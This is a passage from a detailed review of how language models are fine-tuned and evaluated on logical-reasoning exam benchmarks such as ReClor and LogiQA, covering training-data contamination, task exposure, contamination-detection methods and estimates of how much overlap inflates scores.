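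The choice of underlying model mattered far more. DeBERTa, a larger and newer model, scored 75.3 per cent on ReClor after ordinary fine-tuning, nearly as high as Microsoft's leaderboard entry. Adding MERIt's Wikipedia practice raised its score to 78.1 per cent. Replacing RoBERTa with DeBERTa therefore accounted for about 20 of the 22.5 points gained since the first RoBERTa result.

### AMR-LDA and the first score above 90

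Bao, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Meaning Representation-Based Logic-Driven Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning*, replaced LReasoner's word rules with a parser. Their system, AMR-LDA, converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes the graph according to a law of logic, and converts the result back into English. From "If Alan is kind, then Bob is clever" it makes the contrapositive, "Alan isn't kind if Bob isn't clever". Deleting one negation gives a false match for the original, "Alan isn't kind if Bob is clever". The system also uses three other laws, including the rule that "A and B" means the same as "B and A". The model is trained first on pairs made from 14,962 artificial sentences and then on the exam questions.

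This practice raised DeBERTa's average ReClor score from 70.5 to 77.6 per cent, within half a point of MERIt's score. The gain is much larger than MERIt's mostly because the starting score is almost five points lower than the one Jiao and colleagues report for the same model. Bao and colleagues also tried an older method that edits the meaning graphs at random, which raised DeBERTa's score to 75.9, so less than two of the seven points are specific to the logical laws.

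The group achieved the first score above 90 per cent on the ReClor leaderboard by prompting GPT-4, without fine-tuning. It used AMR-LDA to add contrapositives to the prompt. In the keyboarding question, for example, GPT-4 also received the contrapositive of the right option (not K → not W), written out in English. In that form, the option follows from the passage by simple chaining. GPT-4's score rose from 89.6 to 90.2 per cent, or by six questions in 1,000.

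| System | ReClor test | LogiQA test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 55.6 | 35.3 |
| RoBERTa, trained on RACE first | 65.1 | – |
| LReasoner with RoBERTa | 62.4 | 40.6 |
| LReasoner with ALBERT | 70.7 | 41.2 |
| LReasoner, leaderboard entry | 76.1 | – |
| MERIt with DeBERTa | 78.1 | – |
| AMR-LDA with DeBERTa | 77.6 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4, no fine-tuning | 89.6 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4 with AMR-LDA prompts | 90.2 | 58.1 |

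Almost all of the rise from 78 to 90 therefore comes from replacing DeBERTa with GPT-4. The group had not trained GPT-4 on ReClor, though the model's general training data may have included the questions. The prompts seem to have helped more on LogiQA, but the random edits alone raised GPT-4's score to 56.1, so about half of that gain did not come from logic.

Bao and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, and its ReClor score fell from 89.6 to 24.8 per cent, about what guessing would give. A fault in the prompt or in how the program read the answers seems the likely cause, because a model that reasons badly would still often arrive at the answer it gives without reasoning. Bao and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that such prompting harms performance.

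LogiQA scores hardly improved over the same period. AMR-LDA's training raised DeBERTa's LogiQA score by 0.3 points, while LReasoner's augmentation method lowered it from 39.6 to 28.5. A model could outscore graduate students by fourteen points on ReClor and still answer only two in five LogiQA questions correctly, even after training on 7,376 of them. LogiQA scores later almost doubled in a single experiment.

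### Merging the training splits

The experiment is part of the robustness study in which Bao, Gendron and colleagues shuffled the answer options. They fine-tuned several models on ReClor, LogiQA and LogiQA 2.0 separately, then on the three training splits combined. The scores below are for the validation splits.

| Model | Training questions | ReClor | LogiQA | LogiQA 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
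| MERIt | Same benchmark only | 79.6 | 37.9 | 71.4 |
| MERIt | All three | 96.6 | 73.1 | 86.6 |
| AMR-LDA | Same benchmark only | 81.2 | 42.7 | 69.9 |
| AMR-LDA | All three | 97.0 | 75.6 | 87.4 |
| Alpaca-7B | Same benchmark only | 16.8 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | All three | 71.0 | 66.5 | 64.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | Same benchmark only | 30.4 | 25.0 | 19.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | All three | 39.0 | 54.5 | 49.1 |

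Alpaca and Vicuna are small chat models that answer with a letter. Alpaca's first scores are below chance, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, so part of its improvement probably comes just from learning the format. MERIt and AMR-LDA, both built on DeBERTa here, can't fail this way, so their improvement has to come from something in the added questions.

Bao and colleagues credit the volume and diversity of the training data. Jiao and colleagues did find that every model they tried on ReClor kept improving as they added training questions, but the improvement here is out of proportion to the extra practice. MERIt's wrong answers on ReClor fell from 102 to 17 out of 500 after it was trained on additional questions, mostly from a different exam in a different country. Nearly 100,000 RACE questions had raised RoBERTa's score by less than ten points. MERIt's score of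 96.6 per cent is also higher than the 86 to 94 per cent that reasoning models reached on these benchmarks in 2025, even though it is built on DeBERTa, a far weaker model.

Alternatively, the combined training data may have contained some of the validation questions. This could have happened with LogiQA because LogiQA 2.0 contains LogiQA's questions in a new translation. If the questions were divided afresh for LogiQA 2.0, some of LogiQA's validation questions would be in LogiQA 2.0's training split. A random division in the usual proportions would put about 80 per cent of them there.

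Less than that would be enough to produce the result. If MERIt had learned the answers to a share x of LogiQA's validation questions and did no better than before on the rest, its score would be 37.9 + 62.1x, which equals 73.1 when x is 0.57. The same calculation for AMR-LDA also gives 0.57. This doesn't prove that there was any overlap, but an overlap of plausible size would explain the whole gain.

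Alpaca's results support the same conclusion. After merged training, its LogiQA score fell from 66.5 to 48.5 per cent when the team shuffled the options. Option order would not affect a model that had become better at logic, so the drop suggests that Alpaca had memorised answer letters, which it could do only for questions it had trained on.

Some evidence, however, suggests that the questions were not redivided at random. Bao and colleagues had no version of LReasoner trained on LogiQA 2.0, so they used the one trained on the original LogiQA. If the splits had been mixed at random, LReasoner would already have been trained on a large part of LogiQA 2.0's validation split, in the older translation, and should have done very well there. It scored 56.9 per cent, 15 points more than on LogiQA. GPT-3.5, which the team did not fine-tune, also scored 13 points more on LogiQA 2.0, so the newer set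 may be easier. Either what LReasoner had memorised did not help it with the new translation, or the overlap consists mainly of questions from LogiQA's validation split that were moved into LogiQA 2.0's training split.

The ReClor result is harder to explain. By the same arithmetic, the models would need to have learned the answers to about 83 per cent of its validation questions, yet neither version of LogiQA is a revision of ReClor. Chinese examiners or publishers of practice books may have translated GMAT and LSAT questions for their own use, and LogiQA 2.0 does include practice questions from various sources, but it would be surprising if they had reused five-sixths of ReClor. A simpler possibility is that the validation questions got into the combined training file by mistake. The leaderboard could help to settle this, because reused exam questions should also raise the score on ReClor's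 hidden test split, whereas a misplaced validation file would leave it near 78. Bao and colleagues report only validation scores for the merged models.

They also report no search for duplicates, and nobody seems to have published one for these three datasets, or a count of GMAT and LSAT questions in Chinese exams. Searching the two versions of LogiQA would be easy. The public repository *Logiqa2.0 dataset* has separate Chinese files for the training, validation and test splits, and the Chinese originals of LogiQA are also public, so a program could compare the Chinese texts directly and avoid differences introduced by the new translation. Finding LSAT questions in Chinese exams would be harder because the program would have to match texts across languages. Until these searches are done, the merged scores are poor evidence that practice on exam questions makes a model reason better. The results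 from single training splits, about 78 per cent on ReClor and 40 on LogiQA, are a safer guide to how much such practice could help a model of that generation.

### Fine-tuning after 2024

Researchers still fine-tune models for these benchmarks, but they increasingly generate their own practice material. *LFC-DA* (2025) builds on the idea behind LReasoner and AMR-LDA, replacing the hand-written rules or the parser with a large language model. The method starts from nine classic logical statements written as formulas. A program derives further formulas from them, some that follow and some that contain an error, and the language model puts these into ordinary English, using seven styles for each logical form. The model being trained is fine-tuned first on the resulting pairs and then in a second round, and the tests include ReClor and LogiQA. Sentences made from formulas could match an exam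 question only by accident, so at least the first round should be free of the overlap problem.

*VeriLogic* (2026) rewards reasoning that a program can check, instead of training a model to score options. It applies reinforcement learning to three small general models, two from the Qwen3 family and one from Llama 3.1. LogiQA is one of its six benchmarks, all recast so that the model labels a statement true, false or unknown. The method's average score across the six beat that of the best competing method by 1.8 points on the larger Qwen3 model, 6.4 on the smaller one and 5.0 on Llama. Some of this gain may come from extra attempts, because the system can repair a failed proof up to three times during the test. Its LogiQA scores are not comparable with those of models trained to score options, because it chooses among three labels instead of four options.

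## How exam questions enter the training of general models

GPT-4 scored about twelve points higher on ReClor than the best option scorers, although Bao and colleagues had not fine-tuned it on any ReClor questions. OpenAI may still have trained it on many exam questions.

Developers train general models in stages, and exam questions can enter at each one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Developers then fine-tune the model on instructions with example answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers.

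### Web pages and dataset files

*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes a search of three web corpora for questions from Portuguese benchmarks. The researchers counted a document as contaminated if it contained three 50-character strings from the same benchmark question. They found considerable contamination in only two benchmarks, ENEM and BLUEX, which cover well-known Brazilian entrance exams.

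Candidates and teachers routinely copy exam questions onto web pages, but few people copy artificial benchmarks. The same should be true of questions from the LSAT and the Chinese civil-service examination. Leaving out the contaminated benchmarks hardly changed the overall results, so those results did not depend on the contaminated exams. This doesn't show how many points exposure added to the exam scores themselves.

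The benchmark files are also on the web. Anyone can download AR-LSAT, including the answers, from a code-sharing site, and so can a program that collects pretraining text. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) gathers reports of benchmark data in training corpora and models. It lists 432 positive findings, of which 317 concern test splits, 95 validation splits and 20 training splits. The low count for training splits probably reflects what researchers searched for, since few people look for contamination in data that models are allowed to train on.

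Stray benchmark questions in the pretraining data don't necessarily make a model good at tests. Thirty of the findings concern the Pile, a public corpus used to train the Pythia family of models. Yet Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) found in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that these models did no better than guessing on MMLU or on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

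### Practice material and worked solutions

Developers add other exam questions on purpose. *LogiCoT* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 68,983 examples for teaching general models to reason logically. Most come from other logic datasets, but 5,606 are multiple-choice questions from the training splits of ReClor and the Chinese version of LogiQA. The team left out the test splits, so this is task exposure. Leaving out one test split may not be enough for LogiQA, though, because some of its training questions may be in the test split of LogiQA 2.0.

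The same collection is an example of distillation, in which a weaker model is trained on the output of a stronger one. ReClor and LogiQA supply the right answer to each question but no explanation. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questions and answers, had it write out the reasoning, and fine-tuned a small model, LLaMA-7B, on that reasoning. Three annotators rated 200 of GPT-4's explanations from across the collection highly for coherence and completeness. But GPT-4 had been given the answers, so a good explanation doesn't prove that it could have solved the question without them. Anyone who later trains a model on these explanations is also training it on ReClor, even if the description of the data no longer mentions ReClor.

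Since late 2023, developers have also put practice material into pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that Qwen's developers included instructions with answers, and that StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering. They also report that Google and Meta chose the mix of texts for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing which mixes led to better benchmark scores. Even if a developer never deliberately copies an exam question, this kind of testing will favour pages from LSAT preparation sites if they raise the scores.

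Reinforcement learning can give a model a lot of logic practice in a short time. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, on computer-generated logic puzzles. Its score on new puzzles from the same collection rose from 1.5 to 42.6 per cent. When they gave out rewards at random, it reached only 10.2 per cent, so most of the gain depended on rewarding the right answers.

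The results were different on one part of KOR-Bench, another reasoning test. The model's score rose from 27.2 per cent to 82.4 per cent with correct rewards and to 53.6 per cent with random ones. Wu and colleagues found no sign that the model had seen these questions before. They argue that a model that already has the necessary skill can start using it after little training, even with bad rewards. Some of the improvement on reasoning tests may therefore come from learning how to take the test rather than learning to reason.

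The method used on these puzzles would also suit exam questions, because a program can easily check a one-letter answer. The training splits of ReClor, LogiQA and AR-LSAT contain 13,599 questions in total, all with answers.

### What developers disclose

It is hard to establish how many developers use these questions. Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) write in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* that fine-tuning on datasets like LogiQA "has become common practice", but they make this remark in the introduction, without giving a count or specifying which splits developers use.

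Some developers of open models publish lists of their training data. According to *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), the data used to train OLMo 2 after pretraining included GSM8K and a set of competition maths problems. This is good evidence that developers train on benchmark material, but it covers maths rather than logic.

Even with open data, a thorough search takes a lot of computation. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) processed the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the same series. It covered all three fine-tuning sets, which include two million prompts with answers and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, but only a 1 per cent sample of the six terabytes of pretraining text. Such a sample could easily miss a few hundred LSAT questions on a handful of websites.

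### Adding benchmark data on purpose

The effect of exposure is easier to measure if researchers add the benchmark data themselves. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) further trained four small open models on increasing amounts of benchmark material, starting with training splits, then adding the exact prompts used in the tests, and finally the test splits. Their benchmarks included RACE-High, the high-school part of the reading exams that had helped RoBERTa on ReClor, but neither ReClor nor LogiQA.

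The table shows the percentage of questions that LLaMA-2-7B, the largest of the four models, answered correctly. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

| Added to the training data | RACE-High | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 38.5 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| Training splits | 57.0 | 69.6 | 23.9 |
| Training splits and test prompts | 58.6 | 77.2 | 30.2 |
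| Training splits, test prompts and test splits | 99.6 | 99.3 | 37.6 |

On RACE-High, training on the training split added about 19 points, and training on the test questions added another 41. Even without the test questions, phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 52.8 per cent after training on the training splits and test prompts. LLaMA-65B, which is fifty times larger but had no such training, scored 48.0 per cent.

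The GSM8K scores rose much less, even after training on the test questions. GSM8K is not multiple choice, and Zhou and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before giving a number. Memorising the right option is easier than reproducing a whole calculation. A memorised letter may also be less useful to a reasoning model, which works through the question first. But LLaMA-2-7B was poor at maths to begin with, and a stronger model might have memorised the solutions better.

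In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained the four models on MMLU's auxiliary training set, which includes questions from RACE. Three of them then did slightly worse on RACE-High, perhaps because they had adapted to one question format and the test used another.

The scores of 99 per cent are close to a worst case, because the models were small and their training ended with a concentrated set of the test questions. In ordinary pretraining, a test question might appear once or twice among trillions of words, and a model would probably remember it less well.

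### Examples in the prompt

Putting a few solved questions in the prompt is also a mild form of exposure. The model can imitate them, although its weights stay the same.

Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *GLoRE*, tested models on 12 sets of logic questions, including ReClor, AR-LSAT and LogiQA 2.0, with and without examples in the prompt. They drew the examples at random from the same set as the question. GPT-4 averaged 66.34 per cent without examples, 70.31 with one, 71.44 with two and 75.83 with five. ChatGPT improved from 52.10 per cent without examples to 60.32 with five.

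Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to "statistical adaptation rather than true reasoning", but the experiment doesn't show this. In seven of the 12 sets, the model has to assign a label instead of choosing among options, for instance whether a conclusion follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Datasets define such labels differently, and a model can learn the definitions from a few examples. Learning them doesn't make its logic better, but without the examples GPT-4 may have lost points for misunderstanding the task. The published figures are averages over all 12 sets, so the gain on the exam questions alone may have been larger or smaller than 9.5 points.

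### Giving every model the same practice

If five examples can make such a difference, comparisons between models that have had different amounts of training practice are suspect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the problem with 56 models that had been through pretraining only. They described the models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K with a formula:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C passes a threshold c, then rises with log C at the rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are than older ones that used the same amount of computation. This difference was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

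The team then trained all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions before testing them on MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems before testing them on GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became too small to distinguish from zero. Models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking, and one model moved 21 places.

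Newer models were probably ahead because they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, rather than because they had memorised test questions. A further experiment used ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense), which are usually run without showing the model a list of options. Instead, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no clear lead in this format, but they had a large lead when the team presented the same questions with lettered options. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats.

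ReClor, LogiQA and AR-LSAT are all multiple-choice tests, so part of the improvement of general models on them could come from learning to answer by choosing a letter. This is unlikely to explain much of the improvement in recent models, because a model needs to learn that skill only once.

Practising on 600,000 maths problems may teach a model maths as well as test-taking. The older models caught up after this practice, so practice can reproduce the newer models' lead, but that lead may still reflect real skill at maths.

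Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's own training split. Without this practice, two benchmarks put about 76 per cent of all pairs of models in the same order, on average. With it, they agreed on about 88 per cent. Five examples in the prompt got part of the way, to about 80 per cent. (The team reports these results as a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, of 0.52, 0.76 and 0.61.)

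Much of this agreement arises because large models beat small ones on everything. Among models with seven to eight billion parameters, practice raised agreement only from about 60 to 64 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. Equal practice therefore does little to show which of several similar models is best.

It is also unclear whether the method works for logic exams. Zhang and colleagues dropped LogiQA from their study because more than a fifth of the models, most of them very small, did not improve after fine-tuning on it. If fine-tuning doesn't improve a model, giving every model the same fine-tuning can't correct for differences in their earlier training on similar questions.

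Similar experiments with models trained to reason have had mixed results. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning, which scored 27 points higher on average. Most of this lead disappeared after Wang and Heckel briefly trained all the models with reinforcement learning, first on one solved problem and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers. In the second step, they rewarded a model for giving the answer it had reached most often in repeated attempts.

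However, models trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that distillation from a strong model can improve reasoning itself. The result also makes it harder to attribute the gains of reasoning models in general to familiarity with the test, although the experiment covered only maths.

### Different remedies

Training every model on the same training splits does not correct for test contamination. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA-2-7B scored 57 per cent on RACE-High after training on the training splits and 99.6 per cent after also training on the test material. If only one of two developers had trained on the test, giving both models the same training splits would still leave the other developer's model more than 40 points behind. The remedies are to delete the test questions from the training data or to use questions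 that no model has seen.

Deleting the test questions does not remove task exposure, and LLaMA-2-7B reached 57 per cent without training on those questions. Developers could also delete the practice questions, but it is hard to say where they should stop. A web page that explains the answer to an old LSAT question is practice material, and a textbook chapter on bad arguments is too, in a weaker sense.

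Developers also have little reason to avoid training for the test while their competitors do it. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses this as a game in which a benchmark's designer sets the rules and developers then decide how much to spend on raising their scores. Under the usual rules, the game has no Nash equilibrium, so whatever the developers choose, at least one could do better by changing only its own choice. If the designer gives every model the same practice before the test, then under certain conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality.

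Researchers disagree about whether task exposure is wrong. Zhou and colleagues count training on a benchmark's training split as leakage that evaluators should avoid. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call it "not a malpractice" and compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes adopted it.

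Developers have good reason to train models on exam questions. People want models that can find the flaw in an argument, and questions with answers are an ordinary way to teach this. ReClor and LogiQA include training splits for this purpose. Such training doesn't matter much when someone only wants to know whether a model can now solve these problems, but it matters more when they compare two models or take a high score as evidence that a model can reason about problems unlike those it was trained on.

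Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model that has seen three maths problems of a certain kind may have to reason to solve the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by something like "muscle memory". This is plausible for school maths, where many problems follow the same few patterns. It fits LogiQA less well, at least for the option scorers, which still did badly after training on thousands of its questions.

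## Finding out whether a model has seen the test

The most direct way to find out whether a model trained on a test question is to search its training data. Outsiders can seldom do this because most developers keep the data private, so researchers also test the model with prompts or examine the probabilities it gives to words. The result depends heavily on the method. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) checked the same 513 MMLU questions in two ways. A web search flagged 13.8 per cent as contaminated, while tests in which six models had to fill in missing text flagged an average of 72.5 per cent.

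### Matching text

A matching program usually cuts each test question into overlapping runs of words and looks for those runs in the training data, but the rules vary. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3, while Google used runs of eight words for PaLM and counted a question as contaminated if 70 per cent of the runs matched. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for matching strings of 50 characters, according to the *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*.

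Matching on short strings causes false alarms with exams because examiners reuse their wording. "Which one of the following, if true, most seriously weakens the argument?" has 12 words and more than 50 characters, and it appears in any book of LSAT practice papers. A 50-character match may therefore mean only that the training data contained some other LSAT question.

Longer strings avoid this but miss paraphrases, and no string match finds a translation. For example, a search for the English text of LogiQA would miss the Chinese originals. Deng and colleagues tried to catch such cases with a search engine that ranks documents by the words they share with a question. They ran it on two public training corpora, the Pile and C4. Volunteers compared the results with 100 benchmark questions and judged 23 of them to be contaminated. The search took two to three minutes per question, so checking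 the 1,572 test questions of LogiQA 2.0 would take two to three days.

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar entered the first 150 characters of each question into a search engine and looked at the top five results. They flagged a question if the results contained more than 30 per cent of its eight-word sequences and also the text of the right answer. This second condition is sensible because a model learns little about which option is right from a page that has only the question. But the search can still flag a question whose page was never in the training data, or miss one whose page was in the data but has since been taken down.

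### Asking the model for missing text

A model that can recite a question from its opening words has probably seen it before. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) reports a test of this kind on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers gave GPT-4 the start of each question and asked it to continue. They also searched public web text for the questions. Both checks pointed to contamination of only about 6 per cent.

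A long, exact continuation is strong evidence of exposure, but failure to produce one is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the test, because a model can have learned which option was right without being able to reproduce the passage. For LogiQA, the language of the reproduced text would also help identify its source, since the 2020 English wording appears only in the dataset and copies of it.

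Deng and colleagues devised a more demanding test for multiple-choice questions. They replace one wrong option with a blank, show the model the question and the other options, tell it which option is right, and ask for the missing text. They hide a wrong option because a model might work out the right one by reasoning. There are usually many possible wrong options, so an exact match suggests that the model has seen the question. To make guessing harder, they removed questions with simple options, such as "yes" and "no", and questions with two very similarly worded options.

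On MMLU, GPT-4 reproduced the missing wrong option word for word 57 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 52 per cent. GPT-4 reasoned much better than ChatGPT, so the small difference suggests that success depended mainly on something other than reasoning. Two open models, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, scored 0 and 1 per cent, but this doesn't show that they hadn't seen the test, because Deng and colleagues found that most open models they tried ignored the instructions and gave the right answer instead of the missing wrong one.

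After fine-tuning on the MMLU test questions, ChatGPT reproduced nearly 100 per cent of the missing options, so this method can detect heavy, recent exposure. It is much less clear whether it would detect a question that appeared in the training data once, months earlier, among trillions of other words.

A model can sometimes guess a missing option without having seen the question. Deng and colleagues report one success on a question asking which of four things is *not* a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. Told that the answer was "China", ChatGPT filled in "Drug traffickers". A well-informed person could have made the same guess. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies the test to newly written questions that no model could have seen. Its three models still guessed a few of the hidden options, although far fewer than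 on older benchmarks. The rate of correct guesses on new questions of the same kind is therefore a better baseline than zero.

The main weakness of the 72.5 per cent that Reddy M and Karmakar report is that a model may pass their test without having memorised the question. They counted a question as memorised if the model supplied at least half the words of a hidden wrong option, or one word that they had removed from the question. They put the chance of guessing that word at 0.002 per cent, which assumes that a model picks at random from a whole vocabulary. But people can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and language models learn to do the same.

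One of their six models, DeepSeek-R1, never supplied a hidden option or word exactly, yet it supplied half the words of the hidden option 76.6 per cent of the time, far more often than any other model. This seems more likely to come from a fault in how their program read R1's output than from the special form of memory that Reddy M and Karmakar propose. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers. If the program compared all of that text with a short option, it would often find half the option's words but never an exact match. The same fault would also explain why R1 scored only 29.2 per cent on MMLU questions in another of their experiments, while the small model GPT-4o-mini scored 52.9 per cent.

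Deng and colleagues did not test LogiQA, ReClor or the LSAT, and nobody seems to have published how often models reproduce hidden options from them. The nearest result is from Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025). In *DivLogicEval*, they used the test on new logic questions that a program had assembled from formulas. GPT-3.5 reproduced 0.2 per cent of the hidden options, roughly what one would expect from a model that had never seen them.

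ReClor would allow an unusually clean version of this test because it omits one wrong option from each original exam question. A model that could reproduce a long omitted option word for word would almost certainly have read the original question, since that option is not in the dataset.

### Word probabilities

A language model gives every word in a text a probability, based on the words before it. When it has seen a text many times, even the odd words become predictable. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes a method called Min-K% Prob that looks for this. It takes the K per cent of words that the model found least likely and averages the logarithms of their probabilities:

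score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ) / m

Here m is the number of words in that bottom group. Suppose that a sentence has ten words and K is 20, so that m is 2. If the two least likely words have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is −3.9. If the model has learned the sentence well and gives the same words 0.3 and 0.5, the score rises to −0.9. (Strictly, the method works on tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

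The method needs the model's probabilities. These are easy to get from an open model, but companies that sell access to closed models often withhold them. The method also can't distinguish a text the model has seen from one that is predictable. An LSAT passage in plain English about traffic accidents will score higher than one about medieval property law, whether or not the model has read either. Researchers can compare old questions with newer ones the model can't have seen, but then any change in the examiners' style will look like a sign of exposure.

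Another statistical test uses the order of the questions. A model trained on a benchmark's data file should assign the questions a higher probability in the file's order than in a shuffled order. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* applies this test to 14 models and four benchmarks, and treats a result as a sign of contamination if chance would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. By this standard, OLMo-7B had seen TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. However, with 56 pairs of models and benchmarks, chance alone should produce about three such results.

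A test based on question order can detect only training on the dataset itself. It would miss a model trained on every ReClor question from LSAT preparation websites in a different order. This is a serious gap for exam-derived benchmarks, because their questions circulated long before the datasets existed.

### Detection after reasoning training

These methods work worse on reasoning models, which now get the highest scores. For *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on questions from maths and science benchmarks, then tested ten ways of detecting this exposure. Several worked moderately well at first, but all became less reliable after the models underwent reinforcement learning, although the inflated scores remained. When the team trained models that could already reason on benchmark questions,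 almost every method did about as well as guessing. These models had also become more confident about unseen questions of the same kind, so the questions they had trained on no longer stood out.

When such a test finds nothing in a reasoning model, the result is therefore very weak evidence against contamination. The problem also affects other models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable. Landgrebe and Smith are sceptical about machine intelligence in general, but they conclude from the review only that researchers can rarely rule contamination out.

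### How much difference overlap makes

Even a perfect list of the questions in a model's training data would not say how many points the model gained from them. The usual estimate compares its score on the whole test with its score on the clean questions, meaning those that the search did not flag. If f is the flagged share of the test, and F and C are the model's accuracy on flagged and clean questions, then:

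estimated gain = [f × F + (1 − f) × C] − C = f × (F − C)

If the model does equally well on both groups, the gain is zero no matter how large f is. If it does worse on the flagged questions, the gain is negative.

GPT-4's estimated LSAT score rose when OpenAI excluded the questions that its training data supposedly contained. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts the share of such questions at 39 per cent. The text-only version scored 161 on the full test, better than about 83 per cent of candidates, and 167 when OpenAI extrapolated from the remaining questions, better than about 95 per cent. The version that could also read images rose from 163 to 169. If the LSAT scale is roughly linear, the text-only version must have performed at a level of about 152 on the excluded questions.

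Training on a question is unlikely to have made GPT-4 worse at it. The flagged questions were probably harder, perhaps because candidates write most about the questions they find hard. Some matches may also have included only the passage or stock wording, without the answer. With about 40 flagged questions, the result may also be partly due to chance.

The result is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 gained nothing from seeing test questions in training. If the flagged questions were much harder than the rest, GPT-4 could have gained several points from having seen them and still scored lower on them. It may also have seen some of the questions counted as clean. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that OpenAI searched only the pretraining data, not the later fine-tuning data, where developers are most likely to include exam questions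 on purpose.

The comparison also becomes unreliable when a search flags nearly every question. If it flagged 95 per cent of the 230 test questions in AR-LSAT, the estimate would depend on about a dozen clean ones, and one lucky answer would change the model's score on them by about eight percentage points.

Some published gains were not measured by such a comparison. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination added 4 points to MMLU scores by multiplying an accuracy of 74 per cent by the contaminated share of 13.8 per cent and then by a fixed factor of 0.4. By the formula above, this assumes that models score about 30 points higher on contaminated questions than on clean ones, which would require them to get more than 99 per cent of the contaminated questions right. The estimate may still be near the truth for some models.

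Comparing flagged questions with clean ones can't reveal task exposure either. A model trained on thousands of old LSAT questions should improve on both groups, leaving the difference between them unchanged. Yet *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 Large, an early language model, often gained as much from training on data of the same kind as from training on the test data itself.

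### GPT-4 and the 2022 civil-service exam

If an exam was first published after a model's training data was collected, there is no need to search that data for its questions. For *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) collected 1,354 logic questions from the 2022 Chinese civil-service exams. This set, later named LogiQA22, has the same format as LogiQA 2.0. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so its general training can't have included the new questions.

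| Who answered | LogiQA 2.0 | LogiQA22 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 86.00 | 83.00 | −3.00 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 48.76 | 33.22 | −15.54 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 52.74 | 35.16 | −17.58 |
| ChatGPT | 52.37 | 38.44 | −13.93 |
| GPT-4 | 72.25 | 58.49 | −13.76 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.70 | 86.30 | +0.60 |

GPT-4 scored almost 14 points lower on the new exam. Its LogiQA 2.0 score comes from 1,572 test questions, so the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance with other questions of the same kind, is:

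√(0.7225 × 0.2775 / 1,572 + 0.5849 × 0.4151 / 1,354) = 0.0175, or 1.75 points

The difference is nearly eight times as large, so chance can't explain it. Liu and colleagues suggest in *GLoRE* that GPT-4 and ChatGPT may have been fine-tuned on questions like those in the early releases of LogiQA.

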